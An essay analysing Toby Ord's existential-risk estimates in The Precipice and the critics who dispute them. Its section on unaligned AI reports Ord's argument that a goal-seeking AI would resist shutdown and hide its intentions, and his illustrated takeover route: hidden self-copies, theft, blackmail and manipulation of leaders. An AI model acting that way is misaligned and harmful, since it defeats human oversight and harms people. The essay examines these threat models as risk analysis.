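# Toby Ord's The Precipice: why it rates AI riskier than pandemics, nuclear war and climate change

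## The book, its table of risks and what the figures mean

*The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford moral philosopher Toby Ord, is about the hazards that could permanently cut off humanity's future. Ord, who earlier worked on global poverty and helped start the effective altruism movement, argues that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself without the wisdom to handle that power, and that safeguarding the long-term future is the defining challenge of our time. He estimates the chance that each hazard will end humanity's prospects within a hundred years. His highest estimate, 1 in 10, is for artificial intelligence whose goals do not match human values ("unaligned AI"). He gives 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, caused by pathogens that people have deliberately altered or designed, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

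### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Ord's figures cover only existential risks, which he defines as risks of a catastrophe that would destroy humanity's long-term potential. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), he explained "potential" as the whole range of futures now open to people, some of them extraordinarily good. An existential catastrophe could take three forms. Extinction would reduce that range to a single future in which humans make no more choices. An unrecoverable collapse of civilisation would leave the survivors a few meagre options. In an unrecoverable dystopia, people would live on, perhaps in great numbers, under a political or economic system that they could never escape.

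Ord counts only permanent damage to humanity's prospects, so a disaster can kill most of the people alive and still not qualify. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and perhaps one in ten people worldwide, yet Ord told the Future of Life Institute that it posed no existential risk, because European civilisation did not collapse. A 2020 review in the online magazine Undark explains that Ord takes this point from his mentor, the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that a disaster that kills everybody is far worse than one that kills 99 per cent of humanity, because it also prevents every later generation from existing. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would therefore add nothing to Ord's total if the survivors rebuilt, while a dystopia that never ended could count in full even if nobody died.

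### The table

Ord lists his estimates in Table 6.1 of the book. The rows below follow the transcription by Michael Aird (2020), a researcher who compiled a public database of existential-risk estimates. "Anthropogenic" means caused by humans.

| Hazard | Chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
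| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **Total natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
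| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |
| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |

Ord counts natural pandemics among the human-caused hazards because air travel and other changes in society have altered how diseases arise and spread. "Other environmental damage" covers overpopulation, the exhaustion of critical resources and biodiversity loss.

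The individual risks in the table are roughly consistent with the total of 1 in 6, or 16.7 per cent. They add up to 19 per cent, but this sum counts twice the futures in which two hazards would each have been fatal. If the hazards are independent, the right method is to multiply the chances of escaping each one, which are 0.9 for AI, 0.967 for engineered pandemics, 0.967 for unforeseen risks, 0.98 for other anthropogenic risks and about 0.997 for all the small rows together. The product is 0.82, which leaves a risk of about 18 per cent. AI accounts for 10 of the 19 percentage points in the simple sum, more than all the other risks combined.

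The two catch-all rows together add more than 5 percentage points, against 0.2 for nuclear war and climate change combined. In a blog post, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird found them surprisingly high. "Other anthropogenic risks" covers only five things: dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. For these to total 1 in 50, at least one must be 1 in 250 or more, four times Ord's figure for nuclear war. Aird also suspected that the figure for other environmental damage is too high, since it equals the one for nuclear war and is ten times the one for natural pandemics, but admitted having no real argument for this.

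### How to read the figures

In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020), a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ord explains that the numbers are his own judgements. Where a scientific estimate exists, he reports it separately. For example, astronomers put the chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hits the Earth at about 1 in 1.5 million for an average century, but Ord must also judge whether humanity would survive the impact, which no one can measure. He does not think that readers who follow his account of a hazard must arrive at his number. He gives one because words such as "serious" are too vague. A person might call a one-in-a-million risk serious and put on a seat belt because of it.

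Ord's estimates cover the next hundred years, and he dates a catastrophe by its point of no return, which may come long before anyone dies. If warming this century passed a level that made collapse certain in a later one, he would date the catastrophe to this century, because that is when people lost the power to prevent it. Likewise, if humans irreversibly lost control of their future to a machine in 2100, the catastrophe would fall within the hundred years even if they lived on for generations.

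The total of 1 in 6 also assumes that people will do something about the hazards. Ord likens it to Russian roulette with one bullet in the gun. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the business-as-usual risk, if humanity carried on mostly ignoring the dangers, would be about 1 in 3, or two bullets. He expects people to remove one of the two because near misses will make the dangers hard to ignore as the technologies mature, and he thinks a determined effort could remove both. Ord prefers the lower figure for his headline because a probability ordinarily means a best guess about what will happen, and because "business as usual" is hard to define. It might mean that precautions stay at today's level or that they keep growing at today's rate.

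Ord's figures allow for new precautions, so a forecaster who assumes none should give much higher figures even if the two agree about every danger. Ord's examples of hazards that will provoke a response are unaligned AI and engineered pandemics, the two named risks he rates highest. His business-as-usual figure for AI would presumably be well above 1 in 10, but in the interview he gave such a figure only for total risk, which he put at 1 in 3.

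Ord treats some dangers mainly as risk factors, meaning that they raise existential risk by making other hazards more dangerous. This particularly affects the figures for nuclear war and climate change. War between great powers has no row in the table, but Ord guesses that about a tenth of all existential risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight. Aird converts this to 1.7 percentage points, which is 17 times the table's figure for nuclear war. Ord's rough guess for climate change as a risk factor was between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, so its indirect contribution could be up to ten times its own figure in the table.

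### The factor of 3

In the table's caption, Ord says the estimates show the right order of magnitude (the right factor of ten), but that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". This uncertainty affects some parts of the ranking more than others.

| Hazard | Three times lower | Ord's figure | Three times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10 | 3 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 90 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10 |
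| Nuclear war, climate change (each) | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |

AI's lead over engineered pandemics is a factor of 3, so a single error of the size Ord allows can erase it. If the risk from AI is 1 in 30 instead, or the risk from pandemics is 1 in 10, the two are equal. If both errors occur together, pandemics are three times as dangerous as AI. AI's lead over nuclear war and climate change is a factor of 100, and it would survive such errors. Two errors in the worst directions divide it by 9, which leaves about 11. Engineered pandemics also stay ahead of nuclear war and climate change in the worst case, but only by a factor of about 4.

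Errors in the individual estimates could also change the total considerably. If every estimate were three times too high, the combined risk would be about 6 per cent, and if every estimate were three times too low, it would be about 47 per cent. The errors are unlikely to all run in the same direction if the estimates are independent, but Ord made all of them, and a leaning towards alarm or calm would affect each one.

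Aird doubted that a factor of 3 is wide enough. Asteroid risk can be estimated from data and well-established models, but there is little of either for most of the other risks in the table. Aird thought that even after years of research a person might reasonably be unsure how many zeros belong in the number. The largest estimates also have more room to be too high than too low. An estimate of 1 in 10 could easily be a hundred times too high but at most ten times too low, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

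A commenter on the post replied that the two halves of Ord's caveat mean the same thing. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 1 and 10 is the square root of 10, about 3.2, so a number rounded to the correct power of ten is off by at most a factor of about 3. Aird broadly agreed, but added that Ord may have meant only that an error of a factor of 3 would not surprise him, and that larger errors were still possible. The word "easily" supports that reading. This matters because two opposite errors of a factor of 10, rather than 3, would cancel AI's entire hundredfold lead over nuclear war and climate change.

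### Which AI outcomes the 1 in 10 includes

Aird also could not tell how many kinds of AI catastrophe Ord meant to include in the table's only AI row. Ord concentrates on a takeover, in which a system more capable than humans seizes control of the future, because he finds that the most plausible existential risk from AI. But he also mentions a slow slide, in which people hand over more and more power until inhuman values shape most of what happens, and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. Aird adds others, such as a system that tries to follow its operators' wishes but makes a catastrophic mistake, or one that never seeks power but upsets the balance between nuclear states.

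Ord's 1 in 10 may cover all of these outcomes. It may cover only some because he thinks the rest negligible, though that would be odd given that his table includes a risk of one in a billion. Or it may cover some and leave the rest without an estimate, in which case the full risk from AI is higher than 1 in 10. Aird, who tentatively thought that several of the outcomes contribute substantially to the risk, would then have had reason to worry more than Ord's estimate alone would justify.

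Ord described the 10 per cent to Wiblin and colleagues as the chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself and loses control of the future as a result. That description fits a takeover and a gradual loss of control about equally well. It does not obviously fit a dictator who uses obedient AI to rule for ever, since a human would still be in charge. Such a regime might belong under "other anthropogenic risks", where Ord puts dystopian scenarios, so misuse is the part of AI risk most likely to be missing from the 10 per cent.

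### Reception

Reviewers mostly admired the care behind the estimates but argued about their implications. Undark's reviewer called the analysis sober and judged the book better researched than *Our Final Hour* (2003), in which the astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation even odds of surviving the century. The reviewer thought Rees only slightly more pessimistic than Ord, but even odds imply three times the risk. Rees was also estimating a different outcome, since humanity could recover from the collapse of present civilisation. Jim Holt, writing in The New York Review of Books in February 2021, praised Ord's handling of probability but objected to where the reasoning leads. Holt calculated that at a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity can expect six more centuries. Halving the risk doubles that to twelve, and removing every human-made risk raises it to 10,000, so almost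 any sacrifice today would seem worth making. Holt feared that people who reason this way will neglect real, continuing harms such as climate change in favour of "notional threats" such as rogue AI. His objection to unlimited sacrifice is strong whatever the odds are, but his objection to notional threats depends on whether Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI is right. Holt quoted Ord's own concession that the case for existential risk from AI is speculative, but offered no other figure. If 1 in 10 is anywhere near right, people alive today have reason to fear AI for their own sake and their children's, however they value the distant future.

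## How Ord reaches the four figures

Ord starts with natural hazards, which have the longest record. *Homo sapiens* has survived hazards such as asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity each century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 1 in 500 million. The real risk must be far lower, and Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that, based on this record, it is below about 1 in 2,000 per century. The argument covers all natural hazards together, including any that nobody has discovered yet.

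The mathematics comes from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). They assume a constant yearly risk, μ, so that the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt), and calculate how high μ could be before 200,000 years of survival would be very unlikely. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 (about 1 in 870 per century), humanity would have had a 10 per cent chance of lasting this long. At 1 in 14,000 (about 1 in 140 per century), the chance would have been one in a million. The genus *Homo* goes back about 2 million years, and a 10 per cent chance of surviving that long implies a risk of about 1 in 8,700 per century, close to Ord's 1 in 10,000 for all natural hazards together.

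Only survivors can do this calculation, so their record could make the extinction risk look lower than it is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this bias by modelling the time a species needs before it can study its own past. If that time depends on chance, a high extinction risk would mean that most species that reached this stage did so unusually early and had a short record, but the human record is long. In the simplest model, the bias loosens the bounds by less than a factor of 2. It becomes severe only if reaching this stage takes an almost fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, which the researchers find implausible because evolution and culture both involve chance.

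New technologies have no such record. Applying the same reasoning to the two centuries or so since the Industrial Revolution gives an upper limit of about 50 per cent per century, which is too high to be reassuring. Ord therefore has to estimate the risk from each new hazard using other evidence, though he acknowledges that a short record does not show that a risk is high.

### Nuclear war

Ord guesses that there is a 5 per cent chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years, and a 2 per cent chance that such a war would end human potential. Multiplying the two gives 0.1 per cent, or 1 in 1,000. He had expected a higher figure before he did the research.

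The 5 per cent chance of war is a judgement about politics, and the Cold War gives reasons not to put it much lower. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered his crew to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships. The political officer agreed, but the flotilla's commander, who happened to be on board, talked the captain out of it. President Kennedy had threatened to answer any nuclear attack on American forces with a full-scale attack on the Soviet Union. After such a near miss within twenty years of the first bomb, 5 per cent for a whole century may be too low. The ranking hardly depends on this figure, though, because even a 50 per cent chance of war would raise the existential risk only to 1 in 100, less than a third of Ord's figure for engineered pandemics.

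The 2 per cent matters more. Nuclear winter is the main known way a nuclear war could threaten people everywhere. Soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, too high for rain to wash it out, and could stay there for a decade or more. The resulting cooling would shorten the growing season, crops would fail across much of the world and huge numbers of people would starve. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who helped to develop the theory in the 1980s, thought that this could cause extinction, but the scientists who study it now do not suggest that it would. Ord found their view more persuasive than any single result, because specialists in a danger are the most likely to take an extreme view of it.

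Ord's main example of a survivor is New Zealand. It is an unlikely target, the sea would protect it from the worst of the cooling, and its people could fish as well as farm. He finds it hard to see why the country would not survive "with most of their technology (and institutions) intact", in a passage quoted in the blog post *Why I’m less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*. Nick Wilson and colleagues at the University of Otago applied crop models to 38 island nations and found that New Zealand could probably still grow enough food, but that it depends on imported fuel to produce and distribute it. According to a policy brief from the Toda Peace Institute, New Zealand would suffer major disruption and its recovery would be uncertain.

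These findings cast more doubt on the word "intact" than on the 2 per cent. A collapse of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe only if it happened everywhere and was permanent, and Ord points out that civilisation has arisen independently more than five times. Wiblin objected that industry has arisen only once, so survivors might find it harder to regain modern technology than to build cities again.

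Most of the 2 per cent comes from effects that nobody has modelled. Nuclear weapons had existed for about 38 years before anyone described nuclear winter, and other effects may still be undiscovered. Arsenals could also grow, since a country that expected to lose 99 per cent of its weapons in a first strike might build a hundred times as many. Radioactive fallout, which could not have killed everyone even at the height of the Cold War, might then threaten the whole species.

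### Climate change

Ord began the book expecting to rule out climate change as an existential risk, but he told Andy Fitch of the Los Angeles Review of Books that he could not. He most wanted to dismiss a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming evaporates water from the oceans, the vapour traps more heat, and the cycle continues until the oceans are gone and the temperature has risen by hundreds of degrees. According to a paper in *Nature*, no amount of carbon dioxide could cause this on Earth without a brighter sun, but Ord is reluctant to treat one paper as final. A moist greenhouse effect is similar but stops earlier, at perhaps 40°C of warming, which would be almost as deadly. Scientists think this is unlikely too, but they are less sure, and some models suggest it could happen.

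The Earth has been much hotter than it is today without losing its oceans. This is only partly reassuring, because the continents were in different places then, the temperature records are imprecise, and the present rate of warming may have no precedent.

Standard climate models also allow for more warming than Ord had realised. When he wrote, scientists put climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, at between 1.5 and 4.5°C. They gave only a two-thirds chance that the true value lay in that range. Within that range, one or two doublings could mean anything from 1.5 to 9°C of warming. Permafrost and methane clathrates, ice-like deposits on the ocean floor, each hold far more carbon than people have emitted so far. Scientists expect any large release to take many centuries, but they cannot set a firm limit.

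Ord knows of no way that warming would end civilisation for good. At 10°C of warming, parts of the world would become too hot for people to live outdoors, but coasts and high plateaus such as Tibet would suffer less, and he found that substantial areas would remain habitable even at 20°C. His 1 in 1,000 comes mainly from the possibility of a mechanism that nobody has thought of, as nuclear winter once was. He told Fitch that people cannot be more than about 99 per cent sure that humanity would survive very severe warming. If the chance that it would not survive is 1 per cent, his estimate implies roughly a 10 per cent chance of warming that severe. Ord does not state how likely such warming is, so his climate estimate is harder to examine than his nuclear one.

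### Engineered pandemics

Ord rates engineered pandemics more than 300 times as dangerous as natural ones, whose risk he puts at 1 in 10,000. Humanity has survived disease throughout its history, which still offers some reassurance about natural pandemics, although air travel has weakened that reassurance and medicine and quarantine have strengthened it. Natural selection also favours pathogens that spread, and killing the host usually hinders that, but a person can design a pathogen to kill.

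The strength of this intent varies. Some scientists make diseases more dangerous to study them, and laboratories have let pathogens escape. Ord thinks such accidents add little to existential risk because the altered diseases are only somewhat worse than natural ones. States have developed biological weapons to kill on a large scale, but they have strong reasons to spare their own people. A cult or terrorist group might want to kill everyone but would have far fewer resources than a state.

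Ord expects small groups to account for more of the risk than states over the next hundred years, because the necessary skills are spreading. He told the Future of Life Institute that university students had repeated two major biotechnology breakthroughs within two years of their discovery. An ability that one person has today may soon spread to tens of thousands, and later to millions. Very few people want to destroy humanity, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway, did. As more people gain the ability, it becomes more likely that one of them will share that aim. Few such attacks have happened so far, but hardly anybody has had the means, so Ord gives this record little weight for a future in which a hundred times as many people have them.

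He also has little faith in existing controls. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, had four employees in 2020 and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme for years after signing the treaty.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had held back "quite a lot" in this chapter, because a list of the worst possibilities could help someone bring them about. Sceptics sometimes argue that no disease could kill everyone and ask how an attacker would get round the obstacles, and Ord hopes nobody answers them. He also accepts that people should not simply trust those who say they have heard frightening things. These omissions make his pandemic estimate, 1 in 30, the hardest of the four figures to check. He splits the nuclear and AI estimates into two factors that a reader can dispute separately, but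 for pandemics he gives only a total and some of his reasons.

### Unaligned AI

Ord estimates a 50 per cent chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity within a hundred years. If they do, he estimates a 20 per cent chance that they will lose control of their future. Multiplying the two gives his figure of 1 in 10 for AI.

Ord takes the first factor largely from experts. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from the book published in Nautilus, he cites a 2016 survey of leading machine-learning researchers. On average, they gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2061 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In surveys, the public gives similar odds for this century, and Ord thinks anyone with a very different number should have to defend it.

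For the second factor, Ord argues from humanity's dominance over other animals. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees and blackbirds because they think, learn and cooperate better. A more intelligent system would end that advantage, so people should expect to lose control unless they have a very good plan for keeping it. They might keep it if the system always obeyed them or shared their goals. Researchers trying to achieve this have found it much harder than they expected.

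Ord explains the difficulty through reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns to act in whatever way earns the most reward. Human values are too complex for programmers to write into a rule for giving rewards, and researchers cannot yet infer them fully from behaviour. A capable system with a flawed rule would have reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it could earn little reward while off. For similar reasons it would gather resources, resist any change to its goals and hide its intentions until people could no longer stop it. Ord is less worried about a system that only answers questions and pursues no goals.

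Ord argues that a machine clever enough to take over the world would see that people do not want this, but that nobody knows how to build one that responds by correcting its own goals. He is answering some sceptics who find it odd that such a machine could be too stupid to see the conflict. His answer is in the book's full section on AI, which the online post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces.

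An AI system could gain power without robots, just as Hitler and Stalin used words to get millions of people to fight for them. In Ord's illustration, the system first hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers around the world, so that nobody can delete them all. It then takes over millions of machines, uses them to steal money, and pays, persuades or blackmails people to work for it. Human criminals have already done all of these things over the internet. The last step, from something like a criminal empire to control of the world, is more speculative. Ord suggests the system might make itself more intelligent, invent new weapons or manipulate the leaders of powerful countries.

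Ord also answers the objection that nobody would finish building a machine they believed to be this dangerous. He argues that developers will disagree about the danger, and that those who think it is smallest will go ahead. Some may accept a 10 per cent risk to the world because they expect most of the benefits for themselves. States may fear that a rival will build one first.

Ord counts an AI takeover as an existential catastrophe even if humans survive it, because they would have permanently lost control of their future. He told Wiblin and colleagues that even an AI that went badly wrong might not want to kill everyone, since humans could be the most interesting thing within its reach. His AI figure therefore includes futures in which billions of people are alive, whereas nuclear war and climate change count only if they cause extinction or a permanent collapse. AI's lead would be smaller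 if he counted only extinction, but he does not estimate by how much.

The second factor has weaker support than the first. In the 2016 survey, half the researchers put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-term outcome from AI at 5 per cent or more. Ord finds this remarkable for any field, but his own figure is 20 per cent. The table below keeps the first factor at 50 per cent and varies the second.

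| Chance of losing control, if such AI is built | Risk from AI | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord) | 1 in 10 | Above engineered pandemics |
| 6.7% | 1 in 30 | Level with engineered pandemics |
| 5% | 1 in 40 | Below engineered pandemics |
| 0.2% | 1 in 1,000 | Level with nuclear war and climate change |

AI ranks below engineered pandemics if the second factor is under about 6.7 per cent. About half of the researchers in the survey put the odds of an "extremely bad" outcome lower than that, although such an outcome may not be quite the same as an existential catastrophe. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that a total of 2 per cent for AI would not be unreasonable, and that figure would also put AI below engineered pandemics. Ranking AI below nuclear war is much harder to defend, because it requires being more than 99.8 per cent sure that humans would stay in charge of something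 more intelligent than themselves.

### Precedent and uncertainty

Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, pointed out to Ord that his estimates rise as the hazards become less familiar, and Ord agreed that the connection was strong. The more precedent a hazard has, the more data there is to confirm that catastrophes are rare. Humans have 2,000 centuries of experience with natural hazards. Natural pandemics have a long history, but nobody has ever released a disease designed to kill everyone. In the case of AI, humans have never shared the planet with anything more intelligent than themselves.

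Where such data is missing, Ord averages over a wide range of possible risks, and the highest ones contribute most of the average. For example, someone might think it equally likely that the true risk from AI is 1 in 5 or 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 10, and almost all of it comes from the 1 in 5. If new evidence ruled out 1 in 5, the estimate would fall a hundredfold, to 1 in 1,000. Ord accepts that his large, uncertain figures could change more than the others, and in response to less new evidence.

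Koehler worried that this reasoning would lead people to fear most whatever they know least about. Ord replied that ignorance alone is not enough, and that he would be much less concerned about AI without the comparison with human dominance and the argument that a goal-seeking system would have reason to seize control. Some critics think he should still start from a far more sceptical prior (the probability he assigns before looking at the specific evidence).

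Ord's two highest figures for named hazards are for those with little precedent and possible deliberate intent. Lack of precedent does not explain the whole ranking, because full-scale nuclear war and extreme warming are unprecedented too. For those two, scientists can model the physical effects and identify places where people would probably survive. An intelligent enemy, unlike soot or heat, could search for survivors. Wiblin made a similar comparison between AI and disease, which does not easily reach remote settlements or the crews of nuclear submarines.

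### Great-power war

The nuclear row includes only the catastrophes that nuclear war would cause directly, so it understates how much Ord thinks war adds to existential risk. He attributes a tenth of all existential risk to the threat of great-power war. That is more than a percentage point, so nearly all of it must come from the other hazards.

Ord's explanation is that countries that fear war cooperate less and build more weapons. He told Fitch that the atomic bomb was invented amid great-power war, and that friction between great powers then drove the Cold War nuclear build-up. Similar rivalry could speed up the development of AI or lead states back to biological weapons. If it raised the risk from AI by just a tenth, from 10 to 11 per cent, the extra percentage point would be ten times Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war.

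This contribution cannot be another row in the table, because an AI catastrophe that began with an arms race would then count twice. But it does affect which work Ord considers valuable. He told Wiblin and colleagues that people who worry about existential risk tend to admire those who work on asteroids and overlook those who try to ease tensions between the United States and China, although asteroids pose far less risk.

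## Critics who find the figures too high, and how other forecasters rank the risks

### The steps of the argument

James Fodor, who wrote a critical review of *The Precipice* in 2020, thinks Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is about 200 times too high and his estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics is more than 10,000 times too high. Fodor breaks each catastrophe into steps, estimates the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies those chances together.

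| Hazard | Steps, with Fodor's estimates | Fodor's result | Ord's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | A pathogen that could cause extinction is possible (1%); people become able to make it this century (10%); somebody makes and releases it (20%); governments fail to contain it (10%); medicine fails to stop it (10%) | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | People build AI that outperforms them at nearly everything (50%); it is able to take over (10%); it has a reason to (10%); humanity's loss is permanent (10%) | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10 |

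On pandemics, Fodor mainly doubts that a sufficiently deadly pathogen could exist. The worst strain of Ebola kills about 90 per cent of the people it infects, and even killing that share of the world's population would leave hundreds of millions alive. Changing one trait of a pathogen tends to affect others. Ord cites an experiment in which bird flu gained the ability to spread through the air between ferrets, but Fodor points out that none of the ferrets infected that way died. He adds that Ord counts the growing number of people who could misuse biotechnology but overlooks the larger number who will use it to detect and cure disease.

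The last two steps in Fodor's pandemic estimate are open to challenge. Anyone able to design such a pathogen would presumably try to defeat the defences against it, so a 90 per cent chance that governments would contain it looks too hopeful. But even if both defences were certain to fail, Fodor's figure would rise only to 1 in 5,000. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether such a pathogen is possible and whether anyone will make it. Ord deliberately withheld some of his reasoning on these questions. Fodor also estimates only the risk of extinction, whereas Ord includes the risk of a permanent collapse of civilisation.

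On AI, Fodor accepts Ord's 50 per cent for the first step but disputes the later ones. He argues that Hitler and Stalin took over existing institutions through oratory, scheming and the loyalty of followers, not by being the greatest minds of their generation, and that a machine without a body might struggle to win such loyalty. Fodor also thinks Ord assumes a system that maximises a reward, although people often settle for what is good enough. He adds that an AI that did take over might later change its goals, so humanity's loss of control might not last.

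One commenter replied that AI could come to exceed people at whatever skill wins power, including persuasion. The commenter also put new numbers into Fodor's chain and got about 1 per cent. But the chain describes a single system that must first become able to take over and then turn out to seek power. When the commenter assumed many AI systems that already sought power and worked together to take it, the estimate rose to about 8 per cent, close to Ord's 10. How a person breaks the scenario into steps can change the estimate almost as much as the person's beliefs about AI.

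Fodor also doubted in 2020 that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, could handle tasks that lack a clear score. The same commenter predicted that it would within five years, and by 2023 ChatGPT had shown that it could. Fodor's mistake does not affect his final figure, because he had already granted Ord's estimate for the first step.

The size of the risks matters to Fodor because Ord's thesis is that humanity cannot survive many centuries at the present level of danger. Putting Fodor's two figures into Ord's table cuts the total from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 18. Nearly all of what remains comes from the "unforeseen" and "other anthropogenic" rows, so a critic who wants to reject the thesis has to lower those estimates too.

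Ord has another argument for working on these risks, which holds even if they are small. He asked Wiblin and colleagues to suppose that the risk is the same in every century. If it is 10 per cent, humanity lasts ten centuries on average, and halving the risk for one century adds 5 per cent to that, or half a century. If it is 1 per cent, humanity lasts a hundred centuries on average, and the same halving adds 0.5 per cent, which is also half a century. The argument does not show that the present century is unusually dangerous.

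Like Ord, Fodor rates AI riskier than engineered pandemics, but by a factor of 250 rather than 3. Both of Fodor's estimates are below Ord's 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and for climate change. However, Fodor did not re-estimate those risks, and an equally sceptical look might lower them too.

### Thin evidence

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects that the large figures lack evidence. In Pierson and Gibert's *David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Bio(un)ethical, he says that many species last for millions of years, and that he can name only one mammal that a pandemic wiped out, a rat on a single island. If he had to give a number, he would put total risk a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's 1 in 6.

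Thorstad says that after researchers examined asteroids, volcanoes, climate change and nuclear war and found each unlikely to end humanity, concern moved to hazards that are harder to examine. He calls this pattern "regression to the inscrutable" and thinks the findings should have lowered people's estimates for the remaining hazards too. The hosts suggested that the pattern is reasonable, because any risk that exists must come from hazards nobody can rule out. He agreed that any large risk would have to come from such exotic sources, but said that only someone who already knows the total risk is large can infer that those sources are dangerous. Similarly, an author who has confirmed forty-nine of fifty sentences should distrust the last if they already know that one of the fifty is false, but should otherwise find the forty-nine reassuring.

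This is a good objection to anyone who reaches a high figure for AI by elimination, but Ord bases a separate argument on humanity's dominance over other animals. Thorstad's rat is also a better comparison for disease than for AI. According to an analysis by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, one of the main causes of extinction is the arrival of a species that the victim has had no chance to adapt to.

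The hosts also pointed out that effective altruists had warned about pandemics before Covid-19 and about AI before most people took it seriously. Thorstad replied that they had predicted threats to humanity's existence, which have not materialised, and that some had earlier predicted doom from nanotechnology. He disputes the size of Ord's figures, but concedes that if any risk is large, it is one of the exotic ones.

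### Where to start

Thorstad says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By an "extraordinary" claim he means an implausible one, and he admits that this brings the argument back to priors. History cannot easily settle which prior is right because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh explains in *Extinction of the human species*, human extinction would take events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened.

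Ord thinks that starting from a tiny probability and demanding proof is useful in scientific debate, where it guards against false positives and bias. But he told Wiblin and colleagues that it is "just not how rationality behaves", and that people should take a realistic stance on everything. He starts from AI researchers' estimate of a roughly even chance that machines will overtake humans this century. If that happens, he puts the chance that humans stop making the decisions somewhere between 5 and 95 per cent, and he sees no reason to begin near zero. That range would put the risk from AI between 2.5 and 47.5 per cent, so his estimate of 10 per cent is towards the low end.

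Wiblin took Koehler's worry about fearing the unknown further, saying that such reasoning "proves too much", and Ord conceded that the objection deserved more study. It applies most directly to his estimate for unforeseen risks. Nobody can give a specific argument about those, yet he rates them at 1 in 30, the same as engineered pandemics, because people 50 or 100 years ago would have struggled to name today's greatest risks. He found it harder to explain why the figure should not be higher.

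In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, Vasco Grilo, a catastrophic risk researcher, uses history to estimate that the chance of nuclear war causing human extinction is about 6 in a trillion per year. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 per century is about 1.7 million times higher when both are expressed per year.

Grilo's number is the geometric mean of two estimates. For the first, in *Can a war cause human extinction*, he fitted a curve to the share of the world's population that war killed in each past year, then extended it to a year in which war kills everybody. This gave about 6 in 100 trillion. For the second, he multiplied a 1.3 per cent yearly chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon, a 4.2 per cent chance that this leaves the world short of food, and a one-in-a-million chance that the shortage causes extinction. This gave about 5.5 in 10 billion.

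The weakest part of Grilo's estimate is the one-in-a-million risk of extinction he assigns to a year of worldwide famine. He takes it from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, so he treats a famine year as no riskier than an ordinary one. Luke Oman, a co-author of a well-known nuclear winter study, guessed a risk 10 to 100 times higher, though for a more severe winter.

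Grilo's critics mainly object that he does not allow for the chance that his model is wrong. Anyone who gives Ord's figure a 1 per cent chance of being right must put the risk at 1 in 100,000 per century or more, about 17,000 times Grilo's estimate. Staying near Grilo's estimate would require giving Ord less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Grilo replies that a model deserves less weight if it predicts something that history makes very unlikely. He compares extinction by war to a child growing tall enough to reach the Sun. Humans have not existed long enough to rule that out, but nobody fears it. One critic answered that biology rules out such a child, whereas a fitted curve alone is a poor guide to extremes. For example, a bell curve based on ordinary men's heights makes a man of 2.42 metres almost impossible, yet several have lived. Grilo said he had avoided that mistake by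 fitting his curve to the deadliest years. But his data run from 1400 to 2000, mostly before nuclear weapons existed.

Another commenter objected that Grilo considers only extinction. A nuclear war that ruined the United States and its allies might leave a dictatorship in control of powerful AI, and that regime could become permanent. Ord would count this as an existential catastrophe.

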